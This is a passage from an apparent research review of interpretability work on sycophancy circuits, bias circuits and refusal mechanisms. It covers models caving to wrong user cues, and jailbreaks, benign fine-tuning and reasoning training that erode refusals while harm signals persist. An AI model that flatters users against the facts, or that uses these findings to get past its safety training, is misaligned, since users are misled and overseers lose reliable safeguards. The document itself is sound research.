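A researcher might find a harm-detecting circuit in a base model, ablate the same components in the chat model, and see that the chat model still refuses dangerous requests. Refusal may not depend on detecting harm, or training may have moved the detection to components the researcher didn't ablate. To tell which, the researcher would have to extract the circuit again from the chat model. Showing that the original circuit still works after training would not be enough, because the model may now rely mostly on other components.

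The gap between locating and editing also limits what an edit can show about training. If changing a few late weights stops a model from refusing, it doesn't follow that safety training put refusal there or left the earlier layers alone. Likewise, in the wrapper experiment, pruning a handful of neurons was enough to bring back the old ability, but training may have changed others too. The probes make the wrapper account convincing because they detected the old count still present in the middle of the network.

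A crosscoder on a middle layer compares what the two models represent at that layer, but not how later layers use it. In the refusal formula, it would capture the harm signal $h$ but not the weight $w$. If safety training tripled $w$ and left $h$ alone, the crosscoder would correctly class harm as a shared feature, yet the two models could still respond to the same request in opposite ways. A reused feature is also not necessarily value-neutral, since it may have been value-laden before fine-tuning. To find out whether refusal depends on a changed signal or a changed response to it, researchers have to intervene on the harm signal and measure how the rest of the model responds.

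## Does sycophancy have a circuit of its own?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. Because factual questions have right answers, sycophancy is useful for separating an internal signal from the response to it. If a model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion, but changes its answer to match a user's mistake, it had the information to answer correctly and another part of the computation overrode it.

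Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, call this switch caving. They define a cue as text that points to one answer without giving real evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B". The caving rate covers only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and it is the share of these on which the cue makes the model choose the wrong option, $X$. Because the rate ignores shifts too small to flip an answer, they also measure susceptibility:

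$$\Delta p_X = p(X \mid \text{with cue}) - p(X \mid \text{without cue})$$

If a cue raises the probability of a wrong option from 10% to 40%, susceptibility is 0.30, whether or not the model's answer changes.

A circuit that only produced agreement would clearly be value-laden. But researchers have mostly found attention heads that models also use for other things.

### Heads that register a mistake

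A sycophantic model might fail to notice that the user is wrong, or it might notice and agree anyway. To find out which, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares two tasks that use different facts. In the sycophancy task, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks whether it is correct. In the other task, which Pandey calls factual lying, the model judges whether a bare statement is true or false.

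Pandey ranked each attention head by how differently it writes to the residual stream when the proposed answer or statement is wrong and when it is right:

$$I = \lVert W_O\,(\bar{v}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}_{\text{right}}) \rVert_2$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the average of what the head has read from other tokens, and $W_O$ is the matrix that writes it to the stream. For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey took the top $\sqrt{N}$ for each task, so two random lists of that length would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15. Across twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the tasks shared 40 to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

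Some of this overlap is the general reuse found in earlier circuit studies, since unrelated sentiment and topic tasks also shared more heads than chance would predict. But in Gemma-2-2B, the overlap stayed at 13 of 15 heads when Pandey substituted another task that required judging correctness, and fell to 5 of 15 when the task no longer required it.

Two tasks could also use the same heads but different connections between those heads. Pandey checked for this with path patching. Across 275 connections in Gemma-2-2B, the effects on the answer in sycophancy and factual judgement had a correlation of 0.993. In Microsoft's Phi-4, the correlations among sycophancy, factual judgement and lying on instruction were between 0.988 and 0.995.

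Silencing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, so in this model the heads normally keep it down. Silencing a circuit for sycophancy should have lowered sycophancy instead. The model's accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so these heads can't be its only way of telling true statements from false ones.

In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads lowered sycophancy from 100% to 39%. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain either result, because silencing other heads with equally large output weights had a much smaller effect in Gemma-2-2B and almost none in Qwen3-8B. In terms of the refusal formula, both models have a signal $h$ that the user is wrong, but the weight $w$ apparently has opposite signs in them.

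### Same heads, different directions

Pandey repeated the comparison with opinions that have no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, the top heads for agreeing with an opinion again overlapped with those for sycophancy and factual judgement far more than they would by chance. But the direction for opinions was almost perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14. For sycophancy and factual judgement, the average cosine among a model's most important heads was between 0.43 and 0.81.

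One head can do this because its output depends on what it attends to. A Name Mover Head writes "Mary" and "John" along different directions, and a head that carries a signal about whether a claim is true can likewise carry something else when the text contains no factual claim to check. It would be misleading to call the heads common to all three tasks "agreement heads", because silencing them made Gemma-2-2B agree with opinions slightly more often but made Llama-3.3-70B agree 6.5 percentage points less often.

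*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between heads and directions. It distinguishes three modes of sycophancy, which use largely the same heads but represent their information differently. One mode has a very compact representation, but no attention head is specific to it.

The evidence that the heads are necessary does not extend to large models. In Llama-3.1-70B, the shared set contains 57 of the model's 5,120 heads. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages changed sycophancy by only 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Other heads probably compensated, as the backup heads did in the name circuit. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, which affects every component that writes along it, raised sycophancy by 10.5 points.

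Pandey concludes that at this size the shared heads are sufficient but not uniquely necessary. "Sufficient" is too strong, because patching in the heads' activations from prompts where the user was right closed only 13% of the gap between those prompts and ones where the user was wrong. Random heads closed less than 1%, so the shared heads matter, but most of the effect must come from elsewhere.

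### Less sycophancy, same signal

Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base model as Llama-3.1-70B, with new post-training. The new post-training cut sycophancy from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 27 points in the new model, compared with 10.5 in the old one. The new model apparently relied more on the signal that the user is wrong.

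Meta changed many things at once, so Pandey also ran a controlled test, using DPO to train two smaller models to correct mistaken users. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey also trained a linear probe to recognise mistaken users and applied it to plain false statements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe's accuracy went from 0.844 to 0.836 after DPO in Mistral-7B and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma-2-2B. DPO greatly changed how the models responded to mistakes, but their representation of a mistake remained nearly as readable as before.

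The overlap also exists without post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two tasks shared 7 of their top 15 heads, about ten times as many as expected by chance.

### How an opinion reaches the answer

The user offers an opinion in all of Pandey's sycophancy prompts, so the comparison finds heads that respond to whether the opinion is right. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that carry the opinion itself, using multiple-choice science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option.

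To rule out heads that fetch an answer, they also made a third version of each question, with no opinion but with the labels of two options swapped, so that the correct letter changed from, say, D to B. A head that fetches answers should matter in both altered versions, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the version with an opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion began to affect the final token at about layer 12, but the model did not fetch its answer until layer 17. The heads that mattered before layer 17 were specific to the opinion. After that point, the same heads fetched the answer in both versions, and the opinion changed which answer they fetched. Ablating a small set of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and only slightly reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the Mistral and Gemma models tested, the opinion was spread over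 more heads.

The early heads generalise well to trivia questions without answer letters, where eight of the ten most important were the same. But when the user just asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer, so a model can give in to a user by more than one mechanism.

### Four kinds of cue

Gupta and colleagues tested whether one mechanism also covers cues that involve no user opinion. They used four kinds of cue:

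- a user's suggested answer
- a wrong answer that the prompt falsely presents as the model's own earlier reply
- a detail about one of the wrong options that has no bearing on the question
- a worked example in which the same question has a wrong label

The researchers ranked the heads by how many cue-induced answer changes each one reversed when its output was replaced with its output on the uncued prompt. They then replaced the outputs of the top eight heads together on other questions. Across all four kinds of cue, this reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the top eight reversed only 44%, so its mechanism is less concentrated in a few heads.

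The sharing does not depend on pooling all the cues to choose the heads. In the two models where the researchers left out one kind of cue at that step, the heads still reversed 60 to 98% of the answers that the omitted cue had changed.

The experiment can't fully separate cue-following from answering multiple-choice questions. A head that fetches the final answer would pass this test for every kind of cue, because restoring its uncued output restores the uncued answer. The strongest head in Llama-3.1-8B is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that the model starts to fetch answers. Gupta and colleagues accept that their heads may overlap with general answer-selection heads. If they do, the four cues may share a circuit partly because the model uses it to select every answer.

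### Post-training and the prompt-format confound

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because human raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions seems to confirm this, but the result depends on the format of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues gave both versions of six models the same questions, first as plain text and then in the chat format, with markers for the user's and assistant's turns. The table shows how often each version gave in to a cue on questions that both answered correctly without one.

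| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, post-trained | Chat format, base | Chat format, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In plain text, which both the base and post-trained versions can read, post-training significantly lowered caving in four of the six models. Caving also fell in Gemma-2-2B, but that could be chance. It rose only in OLMo-2-7B, and that rise was not significant when the researchers scored the text the model wrote instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. In the chat format, post-training seems to have greatly increased caving in four models, but the base versions of those four answered only 11 to 16% of questions correctly in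 that format even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

The comparison shows that base models already follow cues. But people normally use these models in the chat format, so results from plain text don't show that post-training makes an assistant less sycophantic in practice.

To test whether post-training had built this tendency into the heads, the researchers replaced some of the weights in six of the post-trained model's heads with the base model's. These weights control what a head attends to and what it outputs. Caving barely changed in a fine-tuned Llama model, going from 80% to 81–82%, and fell from 100% to 95–99% in Gemma-2-2B. The result rules out only the copied weights as the source of the difference, because the heads still received input from the post-trained layers below them, and post-training may have changed that input.

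### Two hundred ordinary examples

Very little training is enough to make a base model cave to cued wrong answers in the chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. On questions where Meta's own chat version had caved, the new model chose the cued wrong answer 86 to 94% of the time. A version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples did so 80% of the time, and even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code raised the rate to 81 to 91%. In the model trained on about 200 assistant examples, patching the eight heads identified earlier reversed 54 to 73% of the changed answers, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%.

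The model trained on 200 examples was worse at answering the questions, which could have inflated these rates. A fairer test used questions chosen without regard to any model's answers. On that test, this model and the fully fine-tuned version both had a susceptibility of 0.47.

The change also occurred without training. When researchers placed eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question, the Llama base model caved on 46% of the questions it otherwise answered correctly. It caved on none when they removed the chat roles from the same text. That comparison covered only 41 items, based on 11 different questions.

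None of this text rewarded agreement or gave an example of it. The simplest explanation is that the training taught the base model to answer questions in the chat format, and its existing tendency to follow cues carried over into those answers.

### What the final stage changes

Gupta and colleagues then followed two open training pipelines, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, through their final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In 12 of 13 comparisons the model became more susceptible to cues than it was after DPO, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. This is surprising because a program that checks answers assigns the rewards at this stage, so there is no human rater to please. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights barely changed during the stage.

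To find the cause, the researchers ran the model from before this stage with the attention patterns of the model from after it, and the reverse. An attention pattern specifies how much each token position reads from every earlier one. They swapped the patterns in only the six layers just below the first heads that read the cue, and left all the weights alone. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that a swap moves is

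$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

Suppose the earlier model has a susceptibility of 0.20 and the later one 0.27. If giving the earlier model the later model's attention patterns raises its susceptibility to 0.25, $M$ is 0.71.

For suggested answers, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and 0.61 and 0.62 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, depending on the direction of the swap. However, the whole difference was only about 0.07 on the full set of such questions. Swapping only the queries, the part of attention that sets what a position looks for, moved about half the difference in both models.

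The first control for Tulu failed a rule that the researchers had set in advance. Some random sets of layers had almost as much effect as the chosen six, and these sets included layer 17, which contains an important head in the circuit. In a second round, the researchers excluded the circuit's layers from the random sets, and all 20 new sets in each model had only small effects. The second round is fairly convincing, although the researchers chose this exclusion only after seeing the first results.

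Changing attention at the cue-reading heads alone had no useful effect in Tulu and closed less than half of the gap in OLMo. The final training stage therefore seems to act mostly by changing routing in earlier layers, which determines how strongly the cue affects later computation. The training recipe also matters, since Meta's chat version of the same Llama base model was 0.15 to 0.16 less susceptible than the final Tulu model.

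### Beyond multiple choice

The shared circuit explains much less when the model writes a free-form answer. On open trivia questions, a user's wrong belief changed 154 of the 218 answers that Gemma-2-2B otherwise got right. Patching the circuit reversed only 16% of those changes, compared with 1 to 7% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 7%, barely more than the best random set. Patching worked better when a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, reversing 75% of retractions in Gemma-2-2B and 44% in Llama-3.1-8B.

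Other forms of sycophancy also have a different training history. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disputed it. Another measured how often it shared the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. A third covered social sycophancy, such as excessive validation in personal advice. The table shows averages over the three models.

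| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social sycophancy | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The models became less likely to abandon correct answers after pretraining, which agrees with the plain-text comparison. But social sycophancy rose by about 31 points, almost all of it during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. The final reinforcement learning stage, which only OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had, increased it in five of six comparisons, usually by very little.

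Models may learn in pretraining to follow cues, which could explain why they give in to users on factual questions. This explains flattery in personal advice much less well, because supervised fine-tuning seems to strengthen that flattery considerably. Yang and colleagues found that the four datasets with the strongest sycophancy signal in each model were all from supervised fine-tuning. But they measured that signal as activity along a direction, which does not prove that the data caused the behaviour.

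### Demographic bias

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) tested whether demographic bias shares connections with other abilities. They had GPT-2 and Llama-2 models complete sentences such as "Afghan people are so" and found the connections that most affected whether the next word was favourable. They then corrupted those connections and tested the models on two unrelated tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical and recognising names. The table shows the results for two wordings of the nationality sentence and one sentence about gender and professions.

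| Model and sentence | Bias | Grammar task | Name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, nationality, first wording | −36% | −23% | −20% |
| GPT-2 Small, gender | −22% | −1% | −3% |
| Llama-2, nationality, second wording | −35% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Llama-2, gender | −29% | −6% | −6% |

The damage to other tasks was large for nationality bias in GPT-2 Small but negligible for one nationality sentence in Llama-2. These results don't support a general rule that bias is inseparable from language ability. Chandna and colleagues also did not report results for corrupting the same number of random connections.

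Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) added that control in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, a study of bias in favour of "us" over "them". In Llama-3 8B, patching the top 1% of connections reduced the bias score by 36%, compared with 10% for random connections. But both kinds of patch harmed general language performance. Prama and colleagues interpret this as entanglement between bias and language ability. Since patching random connections also did damage, the method itself probably caused some of the harm.

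Unlike the four kinds of cue, nationality and gender bias had almost no connections in common. This is only weak evidence that each bias has its own circuit, because just adding "As expected," to the start of the nationality sentence also changed most of the connections that mattered.

Favourable and unfavourable completions about nationality did share many connections. The model apparently uses the same pathways to choose a good or bad word for a nationality, and its associations with each country determine which it chooses. In the terms set out earlier, these pathways have a slant, probably inherited from the training text, but no fixed tilt toward praise or contempt.

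### Neutral heads in a credulous model

The heads Pandey found are a good example of a neutral mechanism with evaluative content. They carry information about whether a claim is wrong, and they help one model resist its users while making another more likely to agree. The same information would help a model correct an essay or tell a convincing lie.

Attention to a cue can also either hurt or help the model's accuracy. Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2B's attention to the words "I think the answer is X" to a tenth of its normal strength. This removed 75% of the caving caused by wrong suggestions and 76% of the accuracy gained from right ones. Because the intervention covered every layer, it tests the model's use of cues in general, not just the few heads in the circuit.

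The tendency to follow cues is harder to call neutral. Gemma-2-2B chose the suggested option 71% of the time even when the user began with "I know nothing about this topic and I'm almost certainly wrong", compared with 14% without a cue. A model that weighed evidence sensibly would ignore such a suggestion almost entirely. Since the tendency appears across several kinds of cue and in most of the base models, it meets this report's definition of a disposition.

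"Credulity" describes this disposition better than "deference", because a model can also be swayed by an irrelevant fact or a mislabelled example, where there is no user opinion to defer to. Pretraining could easily produce this habit, because an answer that appears in a text is often correct and the rest of the text usually agrees with it. The habit seems to lie mainly in the routing that determines how much weight a cue gets, since changing attention in a few middle layers strengthens or weakens the habit.

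No one has yet shown that researchers can remove a model's credulity without also removing its ability to use good hints. Accuracy on questions without hints is too easy a test, because a model that ignored every hint would pass it. A better intervention would make the model give less weight to a guess from someone who admits to knowing nothing, but still accept a correction from someone who gives a good reason.

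## Does safety training only connect harmful requests to a refusal?

To refuse a dangerous request, a model has to detect the danger and then decline. According to the routing account, a model learns what hurts people during pretraining, from text about crimes, accidents and poisons. Safety training then links this concept of harm to a refusal. In the refusal formula, $s = w\,h - 0.5$, safety training raises the weight $w$ and leaves the harm signal $h$ unchanged.

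If safety training only connects harmful requests to a refusal, the model's concept of harm is value-neutral and its caution lies in the connection. That would also explain why refusals are easy to lose, since weakening the connection would be enough to remove them.

### Early evidence for a bypass

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied abusive language in GPT-2 medium, which has had no safety training. A linear probe on the model's activations told toxic online comments from others with 94% accuracy, so pretraining alone had given the model some concept of toxicity. They then found MLP neurons whose output vectors point in the same direction as the probe. One vector promotes swear words, and another promotes words such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical". Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer lowered the toxicity score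 of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305.

Next they used DPO to train the model to prefer harmless continuations, which lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic neurons' weights hardly changed (their cosine similarity to the originals was above 0.99), but the neurons became less active. Small changes across many layers shifted the residual stream away from the patterns that activate these neurons. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxicity without removing it. The drop in activity is better evidence for this than the cosine similarity, because every other weight in the model also barely changed.

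Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), a team that included Lee, later found this explanation incomplete. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, they estimated that toxic neurons account for only 2.5 to 24% of DPO's effect in four models. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. An earlier version, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, put the share at 31.8% and found that DPO also strengthens neurons that counteract toxicity. The mechanisms that produce toxicity do survive DPO, but calling such a widespread change a "link" is misleading.

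Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied training that teaches a model to refuse unsafe requests. They treated a request as a task applied to an object, since neither is unsafe alone. For example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or describing the history of bombs is not. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with this structure, labelled some combinations of task and object unsafe, and taught the models to answer those with a fixed "null" token.

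Three training methods, including DPO, all changed the MLP weights slightly so that unsafe inputs moved toward the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs then formed separate clusters, and similar clusters appeared in Llama chat models. Jailbreaks succeeded when their activations resembled those of safe inputs.

This supports only part of the routing account. The artificial models could not have learned a concept of harm in pretraining, because the researchers chose which combinations counted as unsafe. Safety training also made safe and unsafe inputs easier to tell apart, but under a strict routing account the models should have separated them before that training.

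### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal in each chat model they tested depends on a single direction in the activations. Models could not reliably refuse without it, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies 11 refusal directions and finds that the type of refusal a model gives most often depends on which direction researchers use to steer it.

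The original direction came from comparing activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful ones and answer the harmless ones, so the comparison cannot show whether the direction represents harm ($h$ in the formula) or the decision to refuse ($s$), which must be distinct for the routing account to hold.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal by studying its mistakes. They compared its activations for harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused with those for instructions it handled correctly. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for the mistakes clustered by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model accepted was still close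 to other harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model refused.

The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Steering with either one made models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the directions apart, they added a question to each harmless instruction asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering with the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering with the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

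In the refusal formula, the harmfulness direction changes $h$, while the refusal direction changes $s$ but not $h$. The harmfulness direction led to a refusal in one setting and to the word "Certainly" in the other, so its effect on the output depended on what the model was being asked. This meets only part of the test for neutrality set out earlier, because warning that a request is harmful is just as cautious as refusing it. The study did not test whether the same direction helps a model cause harm.

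The harm signal can also persist when refusal fails. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong, and malicious fine-tuning that made a model accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector for Qwen2 that caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the harm and refusal directions are separable, and introduces a fine-tuning method that ties them together.

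These results show how finished chat models work, but not where the harm signal came from. In principle, safety training could have created both directions.

### How sensitive are refusals to small changes?

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for the routing account in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They wanted to explain why models often stop refusing after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data, even though they keep most of their knowledge.

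They measured Fisher curvature, which estimates how much a model's answers change when its weights move slightly. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with a refusal as its target answer. For prompt $x_i$ and target $y_i$, the gradient $g_i$ shows how the log-probability of the target changes with each weight in a block, such as one MLP matrix. The Fisher matrix for the block is an average over the prompts:

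$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in which the weights can move, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how sensitive the answers are to movement that way. A small step of length $\alpha$ along the direction changes the model's answers by approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\alpha^2$$

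where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If $\lambda$ is 2, a step of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.01. If $\lambda$ becomes 11.2 times as large, the same step gives 0.112. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue in a block its sharpness. For comparison, they made the same measurements with 100 science questions and their correct answers.

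Before any extra training, the largest eigenvalue in each block made up an average of 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27.1% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. The researchers infer that refusal depends on a few directions in the weights, mostly near the output. The difference was smaller when they counted the directions that matter, with 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions.

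A simpler explanation for some of this concentration is that refusals reuse the same few phrases, while answers to science questions vary. Similar target texts tend to produce similar gradients, which concentrate the curvature in a few directions, whatever mechanism produces the refusals. A fairer comparison would use a harmless task with equally repetitive answers.

The researchers then gave the model further safety training, which lowered sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Next, they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instruction-following examples. Sharpness for refusals kept falling in the middle layers, but it became 11.2 times as large in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP. Sharpness for science questions became only 1.2 times as large in the same matrix. The researchers interpret this to mean that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts a fragile route from the harm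 signal to the refusal and leaves knowledge mostly intact.

However, the measurement partly depends on the behaviour it is meant to explain. The gradient toward a target answer is small when the model already gives that answer and large when it does not. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and its square becomes 2,500 times as large. A model trained on refusals will therefore look flat when the targets are refusals, and sharper once it stops refusing. The loss of refusals may cause some of the rise in sharpness, rather than result from it.

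That can't be the whole explanation, because less probable refusals should raise sharpness in most layers, but sharpness fell in the middle layers. The location of the change near the output is therefore more informative than the figure of 11.2.

### What a hundred ordinary examples do

The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to harmful requests, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. "After" means after fine-tuning all the weights on the 100 ordinary examples.

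| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful answers, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 6% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 86% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 60% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as released | 7% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

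In a Llama model safety-trained with DPO, the share of harmful answers similarly rose from 0% to 67%. Earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety. So Guo and colleagues also trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least, and it still gave harmful answers more than half the time. Conflicting examples can make the problem worse, but they aren't necessary for it.

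In Qwen, refusals fell sharply while knowledge scores fell by only 3 to 5 points, as the routing account predicts. The Llama results support it less well, because the model with 10,000 safety examples lost about two-fifths of its margin over guessing, which scores 25% on MMLU. When the researchers used low-rank adapters on that model instead of changing all its weights, harmful answers rose only to 11% and MMLU accuracy did not fall. The adapters preserved both refusals and knowledge better, which suggests that at least some of the damage in Llama was general rather than specific to refusals.

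### A patch that had to work

To see what had changed inside the model, Guo and colleagues applied the output step to each layer (the logit lens) just before the first word of the reply. For each layer $\ell$, they compared the highest score among a set of refusal words, $\mathcal{R}$, with the highest among a set of compliance words, $\mathcal{C}$:

$$m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_\ell(t) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_\ell(t)$$

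Here $z_\ell(t)$ is the score that layer $\ell$ gives to token $t$. In the safe model, the scores of refusal words overtook those of compliance words near the output. After ordinary fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and further. This is good evidence that the refusal signal was outweighed rather than erased, but it is little evidence about the concept of harm, because the measure tracks words like those in an apology, not the model's assessment of the request.

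They also patched between the two models in both directions. Copying the safe model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the difference in this margin, and the reverse patch made the safe model favour compliance. They conclude that final-layer computation is the main cause of the change.

The 96.9% figure does not support that conclusion. Only a rescaling step and the conversion to word scores follow the last layer, so replacing the whole state at that point replaces the answer. The patch would have worked nearly as well if fine-tuning had changed only the first layer. The results from earlier layers are more useful. Patches there had less effect, so the fine-tuned model's remaining layers, or information they took from the rest of the prompt, must have moved the restored state back toward compliance. Researchers could test the final layer itself by copying over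 only what its MLP adds to the residual stream.

### Why refusals come back quickly

It took only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" required no further training and lowered harmful answers from 86% to 35% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 60% to 2% in the one with 10,000.

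We would expect fast recovery if the harm signal had survived, because the model would only have to learn how to respond to dangerous requests, not how to distinguish them from safe ones. Ten examples would be a poor basis for relearning that distinction, since they cover very few of the ways a request can be dangerous. *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, a version of the study that introduced the term "wrapper", likewise found that abilities hidden by fine-tuning return within a few training steps.

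But refusal may be easy to learn. The wrapper experiments compared relearning with learning from scratch, and the same comparison would help here. If a model with no safety training also learned to refuse from 10 examples, the quick recovery would be little evidence of what had survived. The effect of the apology is also hard to interpret, because almost any text that begins "I'm sorry" is likely to continue as a refusal. If the same opening also made the model refuse requests for recipes, its effect would not depend on recognising harm.

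### Harm recognition after reasoning training

Checking for the harm signal itself is more direct. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, mainly about mathematics and code. The share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 20% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% in the 7-billion one.

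A linear probe that classified prompts as harmful or harmless had an accuracy near 0.98 in both models, before and after fine-tuning. A second probe used only harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, it did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure of decision, not perception.

If safety training had merged recognising harm with deciding to refuse, damaging one should have damaged the other. The harm probe's steady results suggest that the two stayed separate, which favours the view that training only connects harmful requests to a refusal. But a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the probe could have relied on differences in topic or wording. Zhao and colleagues'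 steering experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's answer about harm.

The collapse of the decision probe is weaker evidence than it seems. Before fine-tuning, the 3B model accepted only 26 of the 300 harmful prompts and the 7B model 41, so always guessing "refuse" would have been right about 91% and 86% of the time. In the first layer where the 3B model's probe beat this baseline, it scored 0.923 against 0.917. Zhu and colleagues write that the refusal rate fell from over 90% to chance, but on their own benchmark the models still refused about 80% and 75% of harmful requests.

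After the new training, whether a model refuses may also depend on the reasoning in its reply. The probe could not detect this, because it reads the end of the prompt, before the reply begins. The 3B model reasoned at length in 46% of its replies and the 7B model in 60%. About 40% of those replies were harmful, compared with 2 to 4% of the others. In about two-thirds of the harmful replies with long reasoning, the model mentioned safety or ethics before complying.

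The 14-billion-parameter model fits this explanation. After the same kind of training, it almost never used extended reasoning, it became no less safe, and its decision probe improved slightly, from a peak of 0.95 to 0.97. Safety also did not decline in the same way in the Gemma and Ministral models tested, so the result holds only for two sizes of one model family.

### Late layers serve other tasks too

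Guo and colleagues place the route to refusal near the output. But every answer passes through the last layers, so a change there may not be specific to safety.

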